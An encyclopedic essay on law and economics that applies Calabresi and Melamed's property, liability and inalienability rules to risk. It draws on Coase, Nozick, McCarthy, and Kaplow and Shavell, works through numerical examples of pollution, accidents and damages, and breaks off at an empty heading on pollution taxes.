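# Property rules, liability rules and inalienability in protecting people against risk

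## Entitlements and the rules that protect them

Property rules, liability rules and inalienability rules are three ways in which a legal system can protect an interest that it favours over a competing one. Under a property rule, nobody may take the interest from its holder without the holder's consent. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a sum that a court or another public body sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, or may sell it only under restrictions. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) introduced the distinction in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Lawyers have since applied these terms to accidents, pollution, contracts, crime and the compulsory purchase of land.

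The distinction matters for risk because many useful activities, such as making cement, driving and handling dangerous viruses in a laboratory, expose other people to possible harm. The law must decide whether those who carry out these activities need permission from the people they endanger, may go ahead and pay for any damage they cause, or may not endanger even people who consent.

### Two decisions

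Calabresi and Melamed argued that every legal system first has to choose between conflicting interests. One neighbour may want to make noise while another wants silence, or a factory owner may want to emit smoke while the people downwind want clean air. The interest that the law favours is an entitlement, and if the state doesn't award it, the stronger or shrewder party wins. In their example, Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall, who is bigger, will take a cabbage unless the state steps in.

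Less obviously, the state also makes a choice when it leaves matters alone. If a driver injures someone and the courts leave the victim to bear the loss, the driver holds an entitlement to be free of liability, and the state will enforce it by stopping the victim's friends from taking compensation by force.

Calabresi and Melamed grouped the reasons for favouring one side into economic efficiency, distribution and "other justice reasons", a residual category to which they admitted they could give little content. An allocation of resources is efficient in their sense if no further change would benefit the gainers enough for them to compensate the losers and still be better off. For accidents, this means minimising the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, usually by putting the burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Distribution matters because entitlements are a form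 of wealth. If everyone starts with the same amount of money and a right to make noise, people who like making noise are richer than a hermit who wants quiet.

The second decision, the article's main concern, is how to protect the entitlement once somebody has it. Under a property rule, the state decides who holds the entitlement and leaves the parties to decide its value. A buyer who does not offer enough gets nothing. *Property Rules v. Liability Rules* (Krauss, 1998) gives the example of Jill, who hears that Jack plans to take her car. She can get an injunction, a court order forbidding him to take it, and can recover the car if he takes it anyway. This is true even if Jack values the car more than she does, since he can show that by making an offer she accepts.

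Under a liability rule, the state must also decide what the entitlement is worth, and the holder is bound by that value even if she would have asked for more. For example, Jack creates small risks for Jill whenever he drives or pushes a trolley through a supermarket, and she cannot get a court order to stop him. If he damages her property, she can claim compensation afterwards, normally at the market price. Krauss observes that this price understates what the property was worth to her, since she had chosen not to sell at it.

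Under an inalienability rule, the state forbids a sale even when both sides want it, for instance because the sale would hurt third parties. Krauss's examples of inalienable entitlements include the right to vote and the entitlement to one's own heart, but not to one's hair. Some inalienability rules are partial. Certain jurisdictions, for example, let a person give away blood or a kidney but not sell it.

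The same thing can fall under all three rules. Calabresi and Melamed used the example of Taney's house. If Marshall wants to buy it, a property rule applies and Taney can refuse. If the government wants the land for a road, it can use eminent domain, the power of compulsory purchase, and Taney has to accept the assessed value. If Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent, the law will not let him sell the house at all. Similarly, a society that bans the sale of kidneys will still award damages to someone who loses one in a car crash. Which rule protects a house or a kidney therefore depends on who wants it and how that person proposes to get it.

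### Four rules for one polluter

Pollution shows how the two decisions combine. Suppose that Taney's factory sends smoke over the land of his only neighbour, Marshall. Before 1972, lawyers recognised three outcomes: a court could forbid the smoke, let it continue and award Marshall damages, or let it continue and award him nothing. Calabresi and Melamed found a fourth by tabulating who holds the entitlement against how the law protects it.

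| | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The victim holds the entitlement** | Rule 1: the victim may enjoin the pollution, and the polluter must buy his consent to continue | Rule 2: the polluter may continue but pays damages that a court sets |
| **The polluter holds the entitlement** | Rule 3: the polluter may continue freely, and the victim must persuade him to stop at his own price | Rule 4: the victim may stop the polluter by paying a sum that a court sets |

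*Property Rules and Liability Rules* (Krier and Schwab, 1995) draws the grid in much this form and distinguishes its columns by whether one party can move the entitlement alone. After a judgment under rule 1 or rule 3, the entitlement moves only if both parties agree. Under rule 2 the polluter alone can force the move, and under rule 4 the victim alone can.

The fourth rule, often called a compensated injunction, looks simple in the table, but it was discovered late. Krier and Schwab found no legal scholar who had thought of it in centuries of commentary on the common law. Calabresi and Melamed attributed this to the habit of learning law from decided cases, in which the rule did not appear. They also thought judges had reason to avoid it, because if 500 neighbours benefit from clean air, a court is badly placed to work out how much each of them owes the factory. Legislatures and zoning boards,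 however, routinely used something like rule 4. In 1972 the Supreme Court of Arizona reached much the same remedy in a dispute over a cattle feedlot, apparently without knowing of Calabresi and Melamed's article.

Inalienability adds two more possibilities, which Kennedy and Fisher include in a grid of six. The law could give Marshall a right to clean air and forbid him to sell it, or give Taney a right to pollute and forbid him to give it up. Calabresi and Melamed mentioned the second in a footnote as a logical possibility that seemed fanciful to them.

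### Bargaining, and what gets in its way

How easily Taney and Marshall can make a deal determines whether the choice among these rules affects the amount of smoke. This argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argued that when A's pollution harms B, restraining A harms A. Earlier economists had mostly considered the harm to B and asked how to restrain A. For example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor at his work, but silencing the machinery harms the confectioner, so the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm.

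His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's unfenced crops. One steer destroys 1 ton of crop a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. The crop sells at $1 a ton, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he must pay that $3 if he keeps a third steer, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 beyond his other costs. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep two steers instead of three, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. The third steer therefore costs him $3 under either law, and he keeps it if it would earn him $5 but not if it would earn him $2.

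Later writers generalised this into the Coase theorem, which in its usual form holds that if bargaining costs nothing, an entitlement ends up with whoever will pay most for it, no matter whom the law gave it to. A judge who awards the entitlement to the wrong party then does no lasting harm to efficiency, because the parties trade to correct the mistake. If Marshall can enjoin the smoke but emitting it is worth more to Taney than clean air is to Marshall, Taney pays Marshall to drop the injunction. If Taney may pollute but the clean air is worth more, Marshall pays Taney to stop.

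The judge's choice still decides who pays whom, and so who is richer. Calabresi and Melamed added that this choice can change the outcome, because what people will pay for silence or for noise depends partly on how rich they are. They also regarded the theorem as true by definition if "no transaction costs" includes perfect knowledge and no obstacles to a deal.

Those conditions do not exist in practice, as Coase went on to say. A person who wants to trade must find out whom to deal with, propose the trade, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than the parties would gain from the trade, the trade does not happen and the entitlement stays with whoever the law gave it to.

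Farnsworth's *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)* reviewed the evidence on whether people bargain after a court gives an entitlement to the party who values it less. The evidence included his own study of twenty nuisance cases that went to judgment. (A nuisance is an activity that interferes with a neighbour's use of land.) He asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had negotiated after the court ruled. None of the parties had, and none of the lawyers thought they would have done so if the other side had won. The lawyers described enmity between the parties and clients who did not want to bargain over their rights. The sample is small, and people who fight a neighbour to judgment are probably angrier than most. Every court may also have favoured the party who valued the entitlement more, which would have left nothing to trade.

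The same review cites other evidence for doubting that people will bargain successfully. Subjects in experiments routinely ask more for a mug or a chocolate bar that they own than they would pay to get one, which conflicts with Coase's assumption that people treat forgoing $3 the same as paying $3. It also means there may be no fact about who values a thing most until somebody owns it. When the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, about real disputes over straying cattle, he found that they settled them by local norms of neighbourliness and paid little attention to who was liable. Farnsworth concluded that one should assume successful bargaining only with caution, but allowed that companies with large sums at stake may behave more as Coase described than private neighbours do.

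### Hold-outs and free-riders in Guidacres

All of these cases involve two parties or a handful. When a deal needs many people, it can fail even if everyone is calm and well informed and stands to gain. Calabresi and Melamed showed this with an imaginary tract called Guidacres, which has 1,000 owners, each owning one of its equal parcels. Each owner values his parcel at $8,000, so the whole tract is worth $8 million to its owners. A neighbouring town of 100,000 citizens would like to turn it into a park, and each citizen would pay $100 on average, or $10 million together. The park would create a gain of $2 million, and some price between $8 million and $10 million would leave every owner and citizen better off.

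Suppose first that the town needs every owner's consent. Each owner can guess that the town could pay more and that it cannot build without his parcel. If 999 owners have settled for $8,000, the last one can ask for a little over $2 million before the park costs more than it is worth, so everyone would like to be last. If 300 of them hold out for $15,000 while the other 700 accept $8,000, the total comes to $10.1 million and the town gives up. These owners are hold-outs, people who refuse a fair price because they can block the deal until they get a higher one. Even owners who are not unusually greedy have a reason to hide what the land is worth to them, and the town cannot tell bluffing from attachment.

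Even if the owners all agree to sell for $8 million, the money still has to come from 100,000 citizens, and any of them can claim not to want a park, hoping to use one that the others pay for. If 25,000 citizens do this, the remaining 75,000 can raise at most $7.5 million, and again there is no park. Calabresi and Melamed called such people freeloaders, though the more common term is free-riders. Their other example is a man who refuses a smallpox vaccination because nearly everyone around him has had one.

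A liability rule removes both obstacles. The town takes the land at an assessed value, so the owners can't hold out for more, and it taxes each citizen according to the estimated benefit, so nobody can free-ride. If the taxes bring in more than the compensation costs, the town gets its park. A liability rule can be worthwhile even where a market could produce the same result. Suppose that fencing out non-payers would cost $1 million, and that $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties would persuade the owners to reveal their true prices. The park then costs $9.5 million and still goes ahead. But if officials could have valued the land and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, a liability rule would have been cheaper.

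This solution undercompensates owners who truthfully value their land above its market price. Suppose Taney says that his parcel is worth $12,000 to him. His neighbours sold identical parcels for $10,000, but he may still be telling the truth, because he may be fond of the place. Officials cannot verify his valuation, so they pay what the land is worth "objectively" and accept that they will overpay some people and underpay others.

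The same two obstacles arise when one factory pollutes the air of 10,000 neighbours. If each neighbour can enjoin the smoke, the factory owner has to buy them all out, and any of them can hold out. If the factory owner may pollute, the neighbours have to raise a joint payment, and any of them can free ride. In either case, a mistaken award is likely to stand. Sometimes, though, the factory could easily buy out its neighbours, but they could not easily combine to pay the factory. Calabresi and Melamed suggested that a court that does not know who can avoid the harm more cheaply should then give the entitlement to the neighbours, because the factory can buy it from them if the award was a mistake.

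### Why the law punishes the thief and charges the driver

If public valuation gets around hold-outs, why does the law not use it everywhere? Beginning economics students ask, for example, why the law does not simply charge a robber what the stolen goods were worth. If he is willing to pay, perhaps he values them more than the owner did.

The penalty for theft exceeds the value of the stolen goods partly because the police do not catch every thief. A thief caught for one theft in four comes out ahead unless he must then pay at least four times the value of the goods. But Calabresi and Melamed argued that this cannot be the whole reason, because the penalty should exceed the value even if the police caught every thief. In their view, a thief who pays only the value of what he took has replaced a property rule with a liability rule on his own authority. If the law allowed that, property rules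 would protect no one, since anyone could take any possession by paying its official price.

That would be a loss because the official price is only an estimate. Imagine a watch with a market price of $100. Its owner got it from her father and would not sell it for less than $300. A thief who values it at $150 would take it and pay the $100, so the watch would go to someone who values it half as much as she does. If the thief had made her an offer instead, she would have turned it down. So the law adds to the price what Calabresi and Melamed called an "undefinable kicker", a penalty large enough to make the thief bargain with the owner instead of stealing. They thought the argument was even stronger for crimes against the body, where an official price is less credible still.

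The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later gave two further reasons, which Kennedy and Fisher summarise. First, if A may seize B's car for a fee, B may seize it back for the same fee, and the exchange could go on forever. Second, an owner who values her car above the official price would have to pay off an unlimited number of possible takers, or spend money on locks and hiding places. Calabresi and Melamed had also noted in a footnote that many thieves steal because they have no money. Charging a price would do little to deter people who cannot pay it.

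A driver who knocks someone down has also taken something without asking, but the law usually treats him differently from the thief. If he was careless, he pays damages; he is treated like the thief only if he did it on purpose. The difference is that the thief could have asked first, since he knows what he is going to take and from whom. The driver knows beforehand only that he is going to drive, or perhaps drive fast, and he might injure anyone on his route. If the law required consent in advance, he would have to negotiate the price of an injury with all of them, and few people would drive or do much else that puts strangers at risk.

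Some cases fall in between. A polluter often knows both what he will do and whom it will hurt, and if he has only one neighbour to deal with, Calabresi and Melamed saw no efficiency reason to let him pollute first and pay afterwards. With thousands of neighbours, his position is closer to the driver's. A landowner who sets a spring gun to shoot trespassers is harder to place. He knows that he will maim somebody but not whom, so, like the driver, he could not have bargained with his victim beforehand. Yet courts make him pay more than compensation. Calabresi and Melamed argued that the benefit of a spring gun is almost certainly not worth the injury and that the landowner can see this in advance. Since courts cannot value the injury exactly, they err on the side of charging him too much.

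Even a driver who could find and pay everyone in advance would be paying for the risk of an injury, not for the injury itself. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a man who asks $1,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a leg. In proportion, he should ask $100,000 for a 1 in 10 chance and $1 million for the leg itself. They thought he might well ask more in both cases, because his price for a small chance reflects his taste for gambling as well as the value he places on his leg.

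## Whether the entitlement is against harm or against exposure to risk

A man who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a leg has sold a risk, though he probably won't be harmed. "Protection against risk" can therefore mean an entitlement against harm, which others infringe only if they hurt the person who holds it, or an entitlement against exposure, which they infringe by endangering her even if nothing happens. Suppose a driver speeds past a pedestrian and misses her by a few inches. He has taken something from her only if her entitlement is against exposure, in which case he has also taken something from everyone else he endangered on the way.

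Calabresi and Melamed wrote of entitlements to be free from harm caused by risky activities, and accident law mostly works this way. A driver normally owes nothing to the people he nearly hit. But exposure alone can be a serious wrong. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The gun does not fire and the sleeper never finds out, so he suffers neither injury nor fear. Yet a bystander could have used force to protect him, and the state could punish the man who pulled the trigger. An entitlement against injury doesn't easily explain why either response would be allowed.

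The four rules can also apply to exposure, as when a driver endangers pedestrians along his route. Under rule 1, each pedestrian may forbid the trip, so the driver must buy everyone's consent before he sets out. Under rule 2, he may drive without asking but must pay each pedestrian a publicly set price for the risk, whether or not he hits anyone. Under rule 3, he may drive as he likes, and pedestrians who want him to slow down must pay whatever he asks. Under rule 4, they may make him slow down by paying a sum that a court sets. An inalienability rule would forbid him to endanger even people who consent, just as a ban on street racing applies even when the spectators are willing.

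Ordinary accident law is closest to a liability rule (rule 2) against harm, because a driver pays only the people he injures. A property rule against accidental harm is harder to distinguish from a property rule against exposure to risk, because the driver would need consent from everyone he might hit.

### Paying everyone beforehand or the victim afterwards

Suppose an activity gives each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $100 a person. If the actor must pay for exposure, he pays each of them $100 in advance, $1 million altogether. If he must pay only for harm, he pays $1 million to each person who suffers the loss, and on average one person will. The expected total is the same, but the amount he actually pays for harm varies. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody suffers the loss, a 37 percent chance that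 one person does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, called payment in advance the Direct Payment Rule and payment afterwards the Natural Lottery Rule. He argued that both compensate people for being exposed to risk. If a risk-neutral person faces a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100, paying her $10 in advance leaves her as well off as before. So does guaranteeing her $100 if the loss occurs, because she is then no worse off whether or not it does. A person can therefore have an entitlement against exposure even if she is paid only after an injury.

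McCarthy thought paying afterwards was usually better because it is much easier. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, paying in advance requires 10,000 times as many payments in the long run. It also requires somebody to work out who endangered whom, which is harder than working out who hurt whom, and to estimate the probability. If officials wrongly believe the chance is 1 in 100,000, they will charge $10 a head, and the group will receive $100,000 for a risk worth $1 million. A payment after the event doesn't depend on that estimate.

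People can sometimes convert one arrangement into the other, as the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Those who receive $100 each can pool the money and give it to whoever suffers the loss. Those entitled to money only after a harm can sell that right beforehand to a company that buys many such rights.

The two arrangements are no longer equivalent when the promise of later payment is worth less than it appears. The clearest case is death, since the victim cannot receive the money. Nozick suggested that if no payment can compensate for death, the next best course might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk. The promise is also worth less if nobody can trace the injurer or if he cannot pay. He is less likely to be able to pay when the losses occur together. Suppose a single accident, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would cost each of the 10,000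 people $1 million. The payment in advance would still be $100 per person, but the injurer would owe either nothing or $10 billion afterwards.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Someone who strongly dislikes gambling will not accept $100 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million, unless she can buy insurance at about that price. A reliable promise to compensate her fully for any loss would satisfy her.

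### A veto for everyone exposed

Both ways of paying are liability rules, because the people at risk cannot refuse. Under a property rule they could, and one refusal would stop the actor. Suppose he asks all 10,000 people for permission, and each agrees with probability 0.999, independently of the rest. On average ten people would refuse. The probability that everyone agrees is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100 people he would succeed about 90 percent of the time, and with 1,000 about 37 percent. For him to have an even chance with 10,000, each person would have to agree with a probability of about 0.99993.

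This result does not depend on hold-outs like those in Guidacres, since a few people may refuse because they are cautious or dislike the actor. Strategic refusal would make agreement even less likely. However, people with the same information and opinions tend to agree or refuse together. Because their refusals are not independent, unanimity is more likely than the calculation implies.

Even so, a veto over every exposure to risk would rule out ordinary life. Smith gives the example of making toast, which carries a minute risk of a fire that kills a neighbour. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, mentions planes flying overhead. Everyone could stop everyone else from making toast or flying. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this. One is to recognise a right only against risks above some threshold. The other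 is to let people infringe the right for a good enough reason, in which case they owe compensation.

### Why not allow anything that is paid for?

Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her, and asked why others should not be allowed to cross it whenever they fully compensate her, so that she is no worse off than if they had left her alone. In effect, he was asking why a liability rule should not protect every entitlement. Calabresi and Melamed had answered that official prices are unreliable, but Nozick's two main replies apply even if the compensation exactly covers the loss.

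One reply is that compensation after the fact gives all the gains from exchange to the person who crosses the boundary. Suppose Jack would pay up to $500 to drive a lorry across Jill's field, and Jill would accept $200 or more. If they bargain, they will settle on a price in between and share the $300 gain. If Jack may cross first and compensate her afterwards, he pays $200 and keeps the whole $300 gain. Nozick saw no reason why the person who crosses should always get all of it. A court could try to award the price that the two would have agreed on, but the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

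Nozick's other reply concerns fear. A man who hears that somebody broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person was lucky. He will feel differently if a stranger says he may break the man's arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does. The man will spend the month jumping at noises. The attacker could also compensate his victim for this fear, but if the law permits paid assaults, many people who are never attacked will be afraid too, and no one will compensate them. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts. He did not think the same of taking a car, since he would not spend a month dreading the loss of his car if he knew he would be fully compensated.

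Nozick acknowledged that it is puzzling for the man to be afraid if he would welcome the broken arm and the money together. His answer was that people fear the bad part of a package, whatever they think of the whole. He also conceded that people who grew up among random assaults might learn to tolerate them. In that case, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why the law forbids assault.

Nozick would not forbid every crossing without prior consent, even though these replies might seem to justify doing so. Sometimes nobody can identify the victim beforehand, or finding him would cost more than the act is worth. The most efficient policy would permit any act that people do not fear, whenever agreement beforehand would cost even slightly more than compensation afterwards. He thought this too permissive where the benefits were marginal, partly because it still treats people as means and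 upsets their plans, but he admitted that he had no precise principle to replace it.

Risk makes the line harder to draw. A single risky act may be so unlikely to hurt anyone that it causes no fear, while thousands of such acts together are frightening, and no single actor is responsible for the total. The natural-rights tradition in which Nozick wrote also offers no obvious place to set a threshold of expected harm above which an act violates a person's rights. It sets no minimum even for certain harms, since it holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights.

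Nozick also considered the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick thought that explicit payment for each risk would be fairer but enormously cumbersome. He noted that children who die from these risks never get a comparable benefit from the bargain. He also thought that society sometimes owes compensation to the people it stops when it forbids a risky activity instead.

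### Rights against risk

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people have a right against every risk. Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, describes her case of a woman who turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that the woman ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. One way to reconcile these claims is to say that the neighbour had a right against the death but not against the tiny chance of it.

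McCarthy reports two of Thomson's objections to a right against risk. Such a right would make merely driving past someone an infringement of her rights, which seems to treat the act as more serious than it is. The right also seems to imply that people owe compensation to everyone they endanger, including those they never hurt.

McCarthy defended the right against risk by denying that rights are absolute. Someone who suddenly needs a drug to save his life may take it from a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday, but he must compensate her afterwards. McCarthy argued that people may infringe the right against risk in the same way if the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person at risk. He measured that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. The pleasure of a country drive justifies a very small risk. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a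 critically injured person to hospital, and exposing someone to high levels of radiation normally needs her consent. Even when the benefits are large enough, people should seek consent unless doing so would be unduly onerous, as it often is when thousands of strangers are involved.

McCarthy answered the objection about compensation with the Natural Lottery Rule. If a motorist is certain to pay for any injury he causes, that guarantee already compensates the people he endangers but does not injure. McCarthy's right against exposure therefore works much like an entitlement protected by a liability rule when the risk is ordinary, and more like a veto when it is severe.

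A simpler way to permit everyday risks would be to recognise a right only against high risks. McCarthy objected with a case in which a man wants to avoid the cost of safely disposing of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a 1 in a million risk. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right. Yet the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 from the pond and 1 from the river. Smith, discussing a similar case, puts the chance that at least one person downstream is harmed at about 64 percent if the risks are independent (63 percent is closer). The objection is serious because a pollutant can pose a tiny risk to each person and still be likely to kill someone.

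Smith found a different difficulty in McCarthy's own account. In Smith's example, a man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder and fires at somebody's head. The risk of death is 1 in 600,000, and with enough revolvers it would be lower than the risk from making toast. Playing this game is still plainly wrong, unlike making toast, even if the two give the same pleasure. McCarthy explained such differences by intention, saying that the man with the revolver intends to impose a risk, while someone doing an everyday activity merely foresees one. Smith replied by supposing that the man's toaster is broken and a third party offers him toast if he plays the game. He wants only the toast, but his conduct is hardly any better.

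Smith also found it jarring that a desire for toast could outweigh a right. He proposes distinguishing risk in the sense of probability from risk in a sense connected with what is normal. His examples undermine McCarthy's explanation of why the game is wrong, but they do less to weaken McCarthy's argument for paying people after an injury rather than before.

John Oberdiek also defends a right against risk, but gives a different account of what exposure takes from a person. According to Smith, he regards even a risk that comes to nothing as a kind of harm, because it diminishes the person's autonomy. This would explain how the man with the gun wronged the sleeper, but not whose estimate of the risk should count. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Oberdiek later answered that risk depends on the evidence, including what a reasonable person would have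 investigated before acting. On this view, a driver who never checks his brakes cannot excuse himself by sincerely believing that they work. A driver who has them properly inspected does not act wrongly just because a hidden fault later makes them fail.

### Whether a liability rule protects a right at all

On McCarthy's account, a pedestrian has a right against people she usually cannot stop. Coleman and Kraus (1986), in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, asked whether someone who can only claim compensation has a protected right at all. On what they called the classical liberal view, a right gives its holder control. Under a liability rule, anyone who pays can take that control, so the rule can protect the value of what the holder has but not her right to it. Economists can avoid this difficulty by treating a right as a guaranteed level of welfare, which full compensation restores.

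Coleman and Kraus rejected both definitions. In their view, calling something a right only marks out an interest or liberty for special legal treatment. Property, liability and inalienability rules then determine what its holder can claim when somebody wants to take it. Whether she gets control or only compensation depends on the purposes of the legal system, not on the meaning of the word "right".

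They also showed that damages can serve two purposes. Sometimes payment makes an act legitimate. A construction company that blasts without negligence may do so as long as it pays for the damage to a nearby garage. In other cases, payment repairs the loss but the act remains wrong, as when a drunk driver rams into somebody and pays for the whole loss.

Coleman and Kraus thought that the arguments of Richard Posner, a leading economic analyst of law, committed him to denying this difference. Posner treated everyone as consenting to a change that leaves nobody worse off. It would follow that a victim who accepts full compensation has consented to what happened to her. Coleman and Kraus objected that she could then withhold consent only by refusing the money, even though she may be demanding it because someone wronged her.

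Reckless driving is also a problem for the view that rights only guarantee a level of welfare. It is inefficient, because avoiding the accident would have cost less than the expected harm, so an economist will want to call it illegitimate. But a driver who fully compensates the pedestrian has given her everything that such a right guarantees. Coleman and Kraus concluded that even a legal system whose only goal is efficiency may need some rights that payment cannot satisfy. Applied to exposure, their argument supports letting a careful driver put pedestrians at risk without asking them, provided he pays for any injury, but denying a reckless driver that permission even if he pays damages.

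## Why damages work better when the parties cannot bargain

Calabresi and Melamed treated damages as a substitute for the bargain that a careful driver and the strangers he endangers cannot make. In *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) went further and argued that for some important externalities (costs that an activity imposes on outsiders, such as pollution), damages do better than property rules even if the court knows little about the harm.

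Their argument depends on the fact that a factory owner usually knows what it would cost him to stop his smoke, while a court usually does not. To choose between banning the smoke and permitting it freely, the court has to guess whether stopping it is worth the cost. If the court instead makes the owner pay for the harm, he compares that payment with his own cost. As Hylton (2005) explains in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, an injurer will then prevent the harm if prevention costs less than the harm, and will carry on and pay if it costs more, which is efficient in either case.

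The argument for damages applies where people cannot correct a mistaken ruling by trading. *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1995) gives the example of industrial pollution that harms many disorganised victims.

### A factory whose costs the court cannot see

Suppose smoke from a factory does $100 of harm on average and the owner could prevent all of it with a filter. The cost of a filter varies by factory and is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $200. Each owner knows his own cost, but the court knows only the range. The cost to society is the price of the filter if the owner installs one and the harm if he does not.

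If the court bans the smoke, every owner installs a filter, at an average cost of $100. If it permits the smoke, nobody does, and the average harm is $100. If it makes owners pay damages of $100, only those whose filters cost less than $100 install them. Half of the owners do so, spending $50 each on average, which adds $25 to the average cost per factory. The other half keep emitting smoke and do $100 of harm each, which adds $50, for a total of $75. A court that knew every owner's cost could not lower this total, because it would order the same filters.

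The same reasoning gives the cost for any damages D between 0 and 200. An owner installs a filter if it costs less than D, which happens with probability D/200. The average cost of those filters is D/2, so they contribute D²/400. The remaining owners carry on, with probability 1 − D/200, and the harm they do contributes 100 − D/2. The average cost to society is therefore:

100 − D/2 + D²/400

| Rule | Who installs a filter | Average spent on filters | Average harm | Total |
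|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free permission | Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Damages of $40 | Owners with costs below $40 | $4 | $80 | $84 |
| Damages of $100 | Owners with costs below $100 | $25 | $50 | $75 |
| Damages of $160 | Owners with costs below $160 | $64 | $20 | $84 |
| Ban | Everybody | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Even damages of $40, less than half the harm, are better than a ban or free permission. The formula is equivalent to 75 + (D − 100)²/400, so an error of $10 in the award costs society 25 cents and an error of $60 costs $9. Small errors matter little because they change only the decisions of owners whose filters cost about as much as the harm they would prevent.

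Damages do so well here partly because a ban and free permission are equally bad. If average harm is $180 instead, with the same range of filter costs, a ban still costs $100. Damages of $180 cost $99, only $1 less, and damages of $40 cost $148. Damages beat the ban only if the court sets them between $160 and $200. If harm is $200 or more, no owner would rather pay full damages than install a filter, so full damages and a ban have the same effect. Hylton reached a similar conclusion about possessions, finding that the two rules are equivalent if no taker values a thing as much as its owner does and nobody can bargain. A court can therefore rely on rough estimates of damages when it is unsure whether prevention is worthwhile. When harm almost certainly exceeds the cost of preventing it, a ban adds little unnecessary cost, while low damages add a lot.

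### What the injurer has to expect

These results assume that the owner expects to pay damages in full. If his victims successfully sue him only 40 percent of the time, an award of $100 costs him $40 on average, and he behaves as if damages were $40. The court could correct this by raising the award to $250. An owner who has only $40 behaves the same way, but raising the award doesn't help because he can't pay more.

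Hylton reports that Kaplow and Shavell showed that damages beat property rules in this setting if awards are right on average, so the court does not have to measure each loss exactly. Suppose half the factories do $50 of harm and half do $150, and the owners cannot tell beforehand which kind they have. Each expects to pay $100 whether the court awards the average loss or the actual one, so the cost to society is $75 under both. Exact awards help only if owners can predict them. The cost then falls to $68.75, because owners of the more harmful factories install more of the filters.

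Much of this informational advantage disappears if courts award damages only for negligence. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compared this rule with strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. A court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm, but to apply a negligence rule it must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the injurer took. In the factory example, the court would have to know the cost of each filter. Negligence is nevertheless the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

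If courts could set the standard of care correctly, strict liability and negligence would both produce the right amount of care. Suppose an injurer spends x on care and causes an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, strict liability makes him bear an expected cost of x + p(x)h. This is also the total expected cost to society, so he chooses the level of care that minimises it. Under negligence, he chooses the same level if the court requires it, because he then avoids liability.

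In practice, courts cannot include everything in the negligence standard. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to check it even if no court could find out whether he did. Strict liability also affects how much he drives. Suppose that each trip costs him $3 in care and still imposes $2 of expected harm on others. Under strict liability, he makes a trip only if it is worth more than $5 to him. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing, so he makes every trip worth more than $3 to him.

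### Victims who can protect themselves

So far only the injurer could reduce the harm. If victims can reduce it too, full compensation leaves them no reason to take care. Suppose the factory has one neighbour, who can cut her loss from $100 to $60 by buying window seals for $20. She must decide before she knows whether the owner will install a filter. The best arrangement is for her to buy the seals and for the owner to install a filter if it costs less than $60. The average cost is then $71, made up of $20 for the seals, $9 for filters and $42 for the remaining harm. But if the court will compensate her for whatever she loses, she won't buy the seals, and the average cost stays at $75.

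The usual legal solution is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who did not take reasonable care. The neighbour buys the seals to keep her claim, and the owner then faces damages of $60. Shavell points out that the defence reduces the informational advantage of strict liability, because the court must work out how much care the victim should have taken.

The defence also does not limit how often people expose themselves to danger. If drivers pay for every injury to a careful pedestrian, she has no reason to walk less along dangerous roads. If only negligent drivers pay, careful drivers drive too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can correct both problems. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a law review article, favours a comparative regime that divides responsibility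 according to how far each side caused the harm. Shavell noted that, more simply, injurers could pay the state for the harm they cause while victims bear their own losses. This would give both sides the right incentives but leave the injured uncompensated.

### Pollution taxes and regulation

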